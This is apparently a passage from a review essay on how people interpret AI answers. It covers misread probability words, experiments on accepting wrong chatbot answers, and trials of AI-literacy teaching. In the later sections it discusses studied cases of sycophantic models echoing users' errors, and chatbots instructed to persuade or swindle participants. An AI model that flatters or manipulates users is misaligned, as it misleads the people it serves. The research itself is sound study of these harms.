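Words for probability are a good test of the argument because researchers can compare the number a writer meant with the number a reader understood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines these words as fixed ranges. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

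Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether the public reads the terms this way. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and used a slider to mark the probability they thought the panel intended. They also marked the lowest and highest values it might have meant. One group had no help, and a second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. In every sentence, a third group saw the panel's official numerical range next to the term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

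When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a chance below 70%. Almost all the errors were towards the middle, with volunteers reading high chances as lower than the authors meant and low chances as higher.

The table of definitions helped only a little. For the four main terms, 13.5% of volunteers gave lowest and highest values that were both within the official limits when they had the table, compared with 6% without it. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%, even though readers had the range in front of them.

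The wording of the test sentences may explain some of this misreading. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Volunteers who were confused by that sentence may still have understood "very unlikely". But volunteers also misread the sentences with "very likely", which were straightforward.

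A much larger study found the same pattern. Budescu and collaborators gave eight IPCC sentences to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean a chance of around 70%. Verma, Howgego and Padma report on the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of people understood the terms as intended when they saw only words, and 40% when they also saw numbers. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own views about the climate influence their answers, even though the researchers had asked only what the authors meant. If he is right, these participants combined the words with what they already believed, as premise 2 describes.

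N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the panel's summaries, saw no reason to change the wording because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it. That is weak evidence that they understood it. Budescu and colleagues note that people assume everyone else understands such words the same way they do, so a policymaker who took "very likely" to mean 70% would have had no reason to complain.

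### "You will probably make it"

The same difficulty arises when a chatbot writes "probably". Suppose Anna and Ben both ask whether 50 minutes is long enough to change planes in Frankfurt, and the true chance is 75%. The chatbot tells each of them, "You will probably make it." Anna takes this to mean a 60% chance, and Ben a 90% chance. The table adds invented readings of other phrases.

| The chatbot writes | Anna understands | Ben understands |
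|---|---|---|
| "There is a fair chance" | 45% | 75% |
| "Probably" | 60% | 90% |
| "Very probably" | 75% | 97% |
| "75%" | 75% | 75% |

No phrase can give both Anna and Ben the right number as long as Ben takes every phrase to mean a higher chance than Anna does. "Very probably" would give Anna the right idea but make Ben almost certain, while "there is a fair chance" would give Ben the right idea but make Anna think the odds were against her. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the chatbot's estimate in this example is already exactly right.

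A misread word does harm only if it changes a decision. Let p be the chance of making the connection, G the benefit of the shorter journey and L the harm of missing the flight. Booking is worthwhile if p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. At the true chance of 75%, p/(1 − p) is 3, so Anna and Ben should book if L is less than three times G. Anna thinks the chance is 60%, which gives 1.5, so she will wrongly decline to book when L/G is between 1.5 and 3. Ben thinks it is 90%, which gives 9, so he will wrongly book when L/G is between 3 and 9. In all other cases, each will decide correctly despite the misreading.

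If the chatbot writes "75%" instead, most of this trouble goes away, though the climate experiments suggest that some readers will still adjust the number to fit their own beliefs. Anna also can't tell from the figure what it is 75% of. It could be all 50-minute connections in Frankfurt, or only those in winter with her airline. It could also mean that about 75% of the model's answers are right when it is this confident.

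People misread even a figure they see all the time, the chance of rain. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in about three cases out of ten. In all four European cities, people judged this the least appropriate of the interpretations offered. They preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area. The researchers advise forecasters to state which class of events the percentage refers to.

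Even experts' probabilities sometimes have no single agreed meaning. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) notes that the IPCC calculates likelihoods using both frequentist statistics, which treats a probability as how often something happens in the long run, and Bayesian statistics, which treats it as a degree of belief. He argues that neither interpretation therefore fits the IPCC's probability terms. He suggests that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method of scoring.

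Readers also have to decide what to do with the figure. Ben and Anna have both read it correctly, but they should act on it differently. If Ben misses his flight, he can take another an hour later, so 75% is good enough for him. Anna is on the last flight before her sister's wedding, so she should probably book an earlier one.

### What a better model could do

The chatbot could ask Anna whether there is a later flight she could take. Razeghi wants models to ask such questions whenever an answer depends on something the user hasn't said. He proposes that the model point to the exact word or assumption in doubt, give at least two possible readings, and ask a specific question, such as which country's law applies. This is a strong reply to premise 4, because a single question can reveal stakes that no developer could have foreseen. But people get tired of questions, and this one only helps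 if Anna knows the answer.

A chatbot with a memory could also adapt its wording to each reader. If it had a record of how Anna responds to "probably", it could write "very probably" to her and "there is a fair chance" to Ben, and both would think of 75%. The argument from the table would then no longer hold, because it assumed that both readers see the same words. But the developer would need to find out what Anna understands, and chat logs seldom contain that information. The scheme would also fail if Anna forwarded her answer to Ben. A model that learns which phrasing a user responds to might also become sycophantic, because Anna may respond best to good news.

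For the veterans and their truck, a useful chatbot would set out the reading based on ordinary meaning next to the one based on purpose, say which sources support each, and decline to rank them where the choice depends on contested values. The veterans would understand the law much better, but they would also have more interpreting to do than with a single answer. Razeghi also warns about "false transparency", in which a system gives long explanations that look open but don't make its assumptions any easier to check.

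A model can also decline to answer or give a more limited answer, such as the airline's official minimum connection time. This is sensible when an error would be serious and the model has little information. But readers interpret refusals too. Someone who asks about mixing two medicines and gets no answer may conclude that the combination is dangerous or that the chatbot refuses all medical questions, and she can't tell from the refusal which is right.

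An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, leaves people with fewer sentences to interpret, but more may depend on each one. If Anna told an agent to book her a sensible connection, she might never see the word "probably". She wouldn't read the intermediate answers, so she would have fewer chances to misread. But she would still have to say what she wanted, and "sensible" is as open to interpretation as "vehicle". She would also have to read the agent's report. If it said that the connection "should be fine", she would have the same problem as before, except that the agent would already have bought the ticket.

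These replies show that a maker can take over much of the interpreting that readers do now. They don't refute the conclusion, because each ends with a person reading a question, a list of alternatives, a refusal or a report. But the conclusion is only that some interpretation remains, which would be true even if it were as easy as reading a timetable.

### From interpretation to training

Razeghi therefore wants users to learn "digital hermeneutics", a form of AI literacy that overlaps with the Critical AI Literacies of Guest and colleagues. Students would compare AI answers with authoritative sources, ask whose perspective is missing, and prompt the model for other interpretations. He also holds that the user, not the model, is responsible for interpretation, which is a claim about who should answer for a decision. He doesn't test whether his lessons would make anyone a better reader.

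Readers may be unable to avoid interpreting words like "probably" and still gain little from lessons on how to do it. People can't help forgetting things either, but most write a shopping list and few take a memory course. To justify a course on reading AI answers, its supporters need evidence that people misread badly enough to matter, that the course makes them read better, and that changing the AI's answers wouldn't achieve more for the same effort.

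The climate experiments offer a small comparison between teaching and interface design. Giving people the table of definitions was a little like teaching them, since it told them what the words meant and left them to apply it. Putting the numbers in the sentence was interface design, and it worked better, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the official range. The table was a very limited lesson, without practice or feedback, so its poor result is weak evidence about how well a course would work if students guessed what "very likely" means, saw the right figure and tried again.

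Weak results from training wouldn't show that engineering is enough, either. A course can fail because it is too short, or because it explains how models work when students needed practice in judging answers. If no course ever taught Anna to read "probably" as 75% rather than 60%, that would be a good reason to give her the number instead. But someone would have to test whether she understood it, and she would still have to decide whether to risk missing the wedding.

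## Experiments on how people treat wrong AI answers

To measure how often people accept wrong AI answers before anyone tries to help them, researchers decide in advance which answers will be wrong and count how often participants accept them.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with nearly 1,400 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some work. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20, and the correct answer is 5 cents.

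In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but the model's age hardly matters because the researchers dictated its answers.

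Participants opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.62 and a response bias (c) of −1.14, so participants were somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones but strongly tended to accept both.

The 79.8% overstates the harm the chatbot did. Many people would have written its wrong answer anyway, and participants probably opened the chatbot mostly when they were stuck. Comparing all participants who had the chatbot with those who worked alone avoids both problems. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having a chatbot that was wrong therefore lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect when unopened,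 the drop was about 27 points on the half of the puzzles where people opened it.

The chatbot did more good than harm even though about half its answers were wrong, because right answers added 25 points. People who had it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people who worked alone. At these rates, it would have helped on balance as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, a threshold that is low because the puzzles are hard.

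More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and didn't reliably become less confident as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of the work to a machine but keeps thinking about the problem. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following as surrender, but they recorded people's answers and not their thoughts, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same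 as someone who just copied its answer.

### Haste, money and feedback

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure, and the third, with 450, tested a reward combined with feedback. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it, along with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

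| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

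With 30 seconds per puzzle, people seemed to lose what little ability they had to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, though the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance. On the puzzle without a chatbot, the time limit clearly hurt people's reasoning, cutting the share who answered correctly from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under the time limit who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People in a hurry therefore have good reason to ask a chatbot, even though they have little protection against its mistakes.

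In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They followed the AI's wrong answers much less often than the other participants, and its right answers slightly more often. A good lesson should have the same effect. The d′ of the paid group was about four times as high as that of the other participants.

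Much of this improvement may have come from participants working harder on the puzzles. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't need special skill with AI to see that "10 cents" is wrong. On the puzzle without a chatbot, 64.2% of the rewarded group answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of the others. That 22-point gap is larger than the 15-point gap on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong (45.5% and 30.7%). Compared with the puzzle without a chatbot, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong fell by about 19 points in the rewarded group and 12 points among the others. These comparisons are rough, because each person saw only one puzzle without the chatbot.

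The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Feedback shows people that the chatbot is often wrong, which money alone doesn't do, and people outside a laboratory often get no feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may never find out that its answer was wrong.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so a language model would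 probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and showed recorded wrong answers to anyone who asked. This time, people without the chatbot declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%.

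The later experiments also measured accuracy. Among people with no money at stake, those without the chatbot got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 if they didn't have the chatbot and 75.9 if they did.

Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, people consulted the chatbot about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. They declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. But people without the chatbot declined to answer 41% under the same rule. The rule would have cost the average person with the chatbot about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for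 those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Money had a modest effect and the chatbot had a large one, regardless of whether the other was present.

In the last experiment, the wrong answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they saw no AI answer. An AI answer can therefore make people less likely to decline a question even when they didn't ask for it.

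### What questions the model fails can show

Because the chatbot was almost always wrong, people could learn hardly anything from it, so the mere presence of an answer must have made them say "I don't know" less often. With a chatbot that is usually right, they might simply have learned the answer. The fall in accuracy shows that the chatbot also replaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, on roughly 18 questions in every 100.

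The marking may explain a small part of that fall. One question asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and the markers accepted "a car" as well as the exact answer, a blue Toyota Aygo. Participants who didn't know could therefore be marked correct for writing "a car", but presumably not for copying the chatbot's wrong answer, "Fiat 500".

Because of the same choice of questions, the experiments can't be used to estimate how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right about the rest. Participants also saw almost no right answers, so the experiments measure how often people accept wrong answers but not how often they accept right ones. Without both rates, we can't tell whether people are bad at telling right answers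 from wrong ones or are ready to accept anything. The fall in "I don't know" from 44% to 3% would have been a success if the chatbot had been right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall can't be sensible delegation, since the tool was unreliable. This is true if delegation is judged by whether accepting the answer turned out well. But the participants weren't warned that this chatbot was almost always wrong, and most got no hint of it during the experiment. They could reasonably have expected it to know more about an obscure film than they did. A confidence of 76 out of 100 would be about right for a chatbot that usually answers three in four such questions correctly. The participants' mistake may have been to assume that this chatbot was as reliable as an ordinary one.

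### Experienced radiologists

In these experiments, people answered puzzles and trivia questions for small sums. Professionals might resist wrong advice better in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the ratings. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

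| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than AI with no AI, so the gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The AI's error rate was high for a medical product, and a short run of perfect suggestions beforehand gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

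*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. With just 30 ratings in each group, this is weak evidence that wrong AI answers don't sway experts, and the mammogram experiment suggests that they do. But both experiments suggest that knowing the subject helps people catch a machine's errors. So does the third puzzle experiment, in which people who solved more puzzles on their own also followed fewer wrong answers.

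### Do people who know more about AI read it better?

AI literacy courses mostly teach people about AI itself, not the subjects they ask it about. If knowing about AI also helps people judge its answers, those who already know a lot about it should judge them better than others do.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance exam and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants got about 13 right on average, three more than a comparison group from an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study offered 452 people a payment for judging their own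 performance well, and the overall pattern was the same.

The result counts less against AI literacy than it seems to, because the questionnaire asks people to rate their own abilities with AI. People who tend to think well of themselves will score high on it and also overestimate how many logic problems they solved. Participants filled it in after the test, so feeling that the session had gone well could have raised both their literacy ratings and their score estimates. Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people estimated their own scores, which isn't the same as how well they told ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone could spot most of its errors and still misjudge their own total.

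Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice tests about AI in most of their seven studies, which avoided the problem of self-rating. In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions and then said how far they would let a chatbot do their writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.05 points. A student who got 21 questions right would be about 0.4 points less willing than one who got 13 right, which is a small difference. In another study, people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge reported using AI tools less over the previous six months.

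Most of the people Tully and colleagues polled had expected the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would be more interested in it. So had all 36 executives they asked at a large insurance company. People who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical, and this accounted statistically for part of their greater enthusiasm. Tully and colleagues' explanation recalls Weizenbaum's hope that a program's magic would crumble once someone explained it. People who knew more rated AI as more capable and feared it less, but were still less keen to use it. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

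Tully and colleagues didn't test whether people who knew more about AI could pick out its wrong answers. People can want to use AI less without being any better at judging what it says. A student who refuses to let a chatbot write her essay avoids its errors, but she also misses its good suggestions.

### Why these correlations can't settle what teaching would do

Even with perfect tests of AI knowledge and reading, a survey couldn't settle whether learning about AI helps people reject wrong answers, because people aren't assigned their knowledge of AI at random. Suppose that enthusiasts accept 80% of wrong answers and everyone else accepts 60%. The enthusiasts then read up on AI, which cuts their rate to 70%. A survey would now find that people who know about AI accept more wrong answers than people who don't, even though learning lowered the enthusiasts' rate. If cautious people were the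 ones who read up on AI, learning about it would look effective even if it had no effect.

People's experiences with chatbots can also affect how much they know about them. Someone who uses chatbots every day will pick up facts about them, and someone whom a chatbot has badly misled may find out why. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may also have raised their trust.

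The link between existing knowledge and good judgement might also be weak because people who know how models work have never practised checking an answer. To find out what teaching does, researchers have to randomly assign some people to get the lesson and others to go without, then compare the two groups on both acceptance rates.

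## Trials of teaching people to read AI answers

Few researchers have tested whether teaching people to read AI answers works. Far more have tested whether AI classes raise pupils' AI literacy scores, and they do. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), combined 57 results from 16 articles and found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil above about four-fifths of her classmates. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* pooled 64 studies from 2019 to 2023 and found almost the same overall effect of AI classes.

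Higher scores needn't mean that pupils accept fewer wrong answers, and hardly any studies check whether they do. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* reviewed 27 studies, 19 of which recorded how learners reacted to the course, such as whether they were satisfied. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for training teachers also rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

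Ratings can rise simply because a course has made a topic familiar. After the course in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), ratings for detecting hallucinations and for verifying AI output each rose by more than a standard deviation, but these ratings don't measure how many hallucinations a person would catch. Knowledge tests can also give conflicting results. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on a robotics programme improved on end-of-unit quizzes but not significantly on two general tests of AI literacy.

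No meta-analysis seems to have pooled the effects of teaching on over-reliance or under-reliance on AI, and there may be too few trials to pool. For comparison, *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) drew on 64 controlled experiments about teaching people to judge whether a source is credible.

Four trials observed how people used an AI after a lesson. The lessons combine facts about models, practice in checking answers and practice in writing prompts, and each should have a different effect. Facts about how models fail give readers an idea of how often to expect errors, so they should mainly change how sure readers need to be before accepting an answer. Practice in checking should make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they learn what wrong answers look like. Better prompts produce better answers, which would help even readers who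 are no better at judging them.

### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson made up mostly of facts. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts, and analysed the results of 36. The 17 students in the control group read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction, then an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next token, its limitations, with screenshots of real mistakes, and tips on using it wisely. These 19 spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

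All the students then tried eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students could accept that answer or choose from four others.

Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. In one wrong answer, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion. Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and that gap is much less likely to be due to chance. On average, a student who had read the full text accepted 0.3 fewer wrong answers and rejected 0.7 more right ones than a student in the control group.

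These rates give a response bias (c) of −0.51 in the control group and −0.15 among students who read the full text, so the text seems to have made them less ready to accept answers. Their sensitivity (d′) was also lower, at 0.37 compared with 0.73, which means the text acted much like a general warning.

The trial was too small to support the paper's title. The true effect on over-reliance could plausibly range from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru would have needed about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of seven points. They suspect that a larger trial would still find only a small effect, but their data are also consistent with a large one. They also left out five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, which removed some of the least patient readers from one group only.

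Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general dislike should have made them reject more wrong answers too. But the students did reject slightly more wrong answers, and there were too few students to tell whether acceptance of wrong answers really fell by less than acceptance of right ones.

Students also did little better than chance at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right one 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. The tips on writing prompts didn't help either, since students saw only screenshots and couldn't ask ChatGPT anything.

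Short texts have worked better elsewhere. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that the AI became less accurate on unfamiliar data. A warning like this at least gives readers some idea which answers to doubt. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust ChatGPT differently.

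### Two hours in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson with more practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how LLMs generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They discussed common faults in AI answers as a class, then worked on prompts in small groups. For each prompt, they predicted whether it would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked a further question if needed.

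Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace with their own. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer. A control group solved the same problems without attending the workshop.

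| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The gap for complete prompts could be due to chance. The other differences were statistically significant, and the largest was in follow-up questions. Pupils in the control group also tended to do worse when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, but pupils who had attended the workshop did not, so the workshop may have taught them what a prompt needs to contain as well as when to distrust one.

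However, the groups were not random. The timetable determined which group each class joined, and nobody measured how good the pupils were at science beforehand, so a one-point difference in the final score could easily have existed before the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The statistical tests also treated pupils in the same class as independent, although classmates share teachers and habits, so the results are less certain than they appear.

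Clerc and colleagues calculated how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′). The average d′ was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, which changes little when d′ is low (under the bell-curve assumptions, ln β = c × d′). The acceptance rates in the table give a c, another measure of bias, of −0.35 with the workshop and −0.62 without it, so pupils who attended seem to have become warier of suggested prompts in general.

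These figures measure how well pupils judged prompts, which is a different skill from judging answers. But pupils also said whether they thought the chatbot's answers were correct. In both groups, their judgements depended on whether the prompt had been complete, and this link was significantly stronger after the workshop. This is the best sign in any of the four trials that a lesson made pupils more sensitive to bad answers, but it is inconclusive because the comparison covers only the prompts that pupils chose to accept, and the two groups accepted different ones.

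### Playing the part of a model

LLMimic is a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as an LLM in training, first predicting the next token, then imitating model answers, and finally choosing between two acceptable replies to earn a reward. A wrong choice raises an error score on the screen. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 of them.

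Afterwards, each participant talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, as a swindler would, and the third helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Fan and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or picked a promoted hotel.

Players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for people who watched the video. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. In the control group, 32.4% of those who met the swindler agreed to pay, so if the effect was the same in every scenario, the game would have cut that to about 22%. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

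The rise in literacy ratings doesn't seem to explain the fall in persuasion, because people with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded. Trust doesn't explain it either, because trust fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Players were persuaded less often by both the charity and the swindler, which suggests that the game made them more suspicious overall without helping them tell good requests from bad. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation but also see signs of better judgement. Among participants who agreed to pay, players promised more than video-watchers to the charity (an average of $72 compared with $63) and less to the swindler ($43 compared with $61). This evidence is weak, since only some participants agreed to pay and all of them knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

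The game may have worked mainly as a warning, because it included examples of manipulation and showed players how models use emotional appeals. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning alone in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with an LLM instructed to change their views, and showed some of them a brief warning that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their beliefs by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally.

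Orchinik and Rand call the warning an AI literacy intervention, but it is closer to a nudge than a course and may have to appear every time. A smaller change in belief is not always an improvement, because a persuasive chatbot may be right.

General lessons about AI may do little to help people resist AI persuasion unless the lessons cover it directly. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), a pilot study with 14 participants, scores on an AI literacy scale rose significantly in every area except dealing with AI persuasion, where the average went from 25.4 to 25.9.

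### Prompts that discourage flattery

A sycophantic model makes some errors because of what the user writes, so users may be able to prevent those errors by writing differently. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested this with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. In each of four imagined survival scenarios, participants ranked items by importance, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. They did two scenarios before a lesson and two after.

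All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to notice when the AI was merely agreeing with them, and learned five techniques for preventing it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

GPT-4o gave worse advice to people who started with worse rankings. For every four items in a participant's first ranking that experts would not have chosen, the AI's advice contained about one more wrong item. Participants' final rankings were worse when the AI repeated more of their errors. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that the repetition need not come from a tendency to please, since a model may reuse items just because they are already in the conversation.

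After the lesson on sycophancy, the odds that the AI would put a participant's wrong items in exactly the positions she had given them were about three-quarters lower than in the group given general tips. But the AI still repeated wrong items as often as before, though in different positions, and the lesson had no significant effect on participants' final rankings.

Koyuturk and colleagues show that the AI's advice became less like the user's ranking, but not that it became more like the experts', although they describe the reduced copying as an improvement in the advice. On a related measure, the sycophancy group's AI had also started out following users' rankings more closely than the other group's, so some of the fall may be the two groups returning to similar levels. Because both groups watched the literacy video, the trial can't show whether the video helped. Neither group's final rankings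 improved significantly after the lesson.

The lesson may also have failed because people didn't apply it. Koyuturk and colleagues plan to analyse which techniques participants used. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the techniques are weak or were seldom tried.

### Which lessons improved judgement

| Trial | Main content of the lesson | Self-rated AI literacy | Behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
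| Puppart and Aru | Facts | Higher on two of three questions | Rejected more right answers, with no clear change for wrong ones | Not reported by group |
| Clerc and colleagues | Facts, checking and prompting | Barely changed | Accepted fewer incomplete prompts, asked more follow-up questions | Slightly higher |
| Fan and colleagues | Facts, through role play | Higher | Less often persuaded, including by a charity | No right answer to compare with |
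| Koyuturk and colleagues | Prompting | Not reported | AI copied the position of fewer errors | No clear change |

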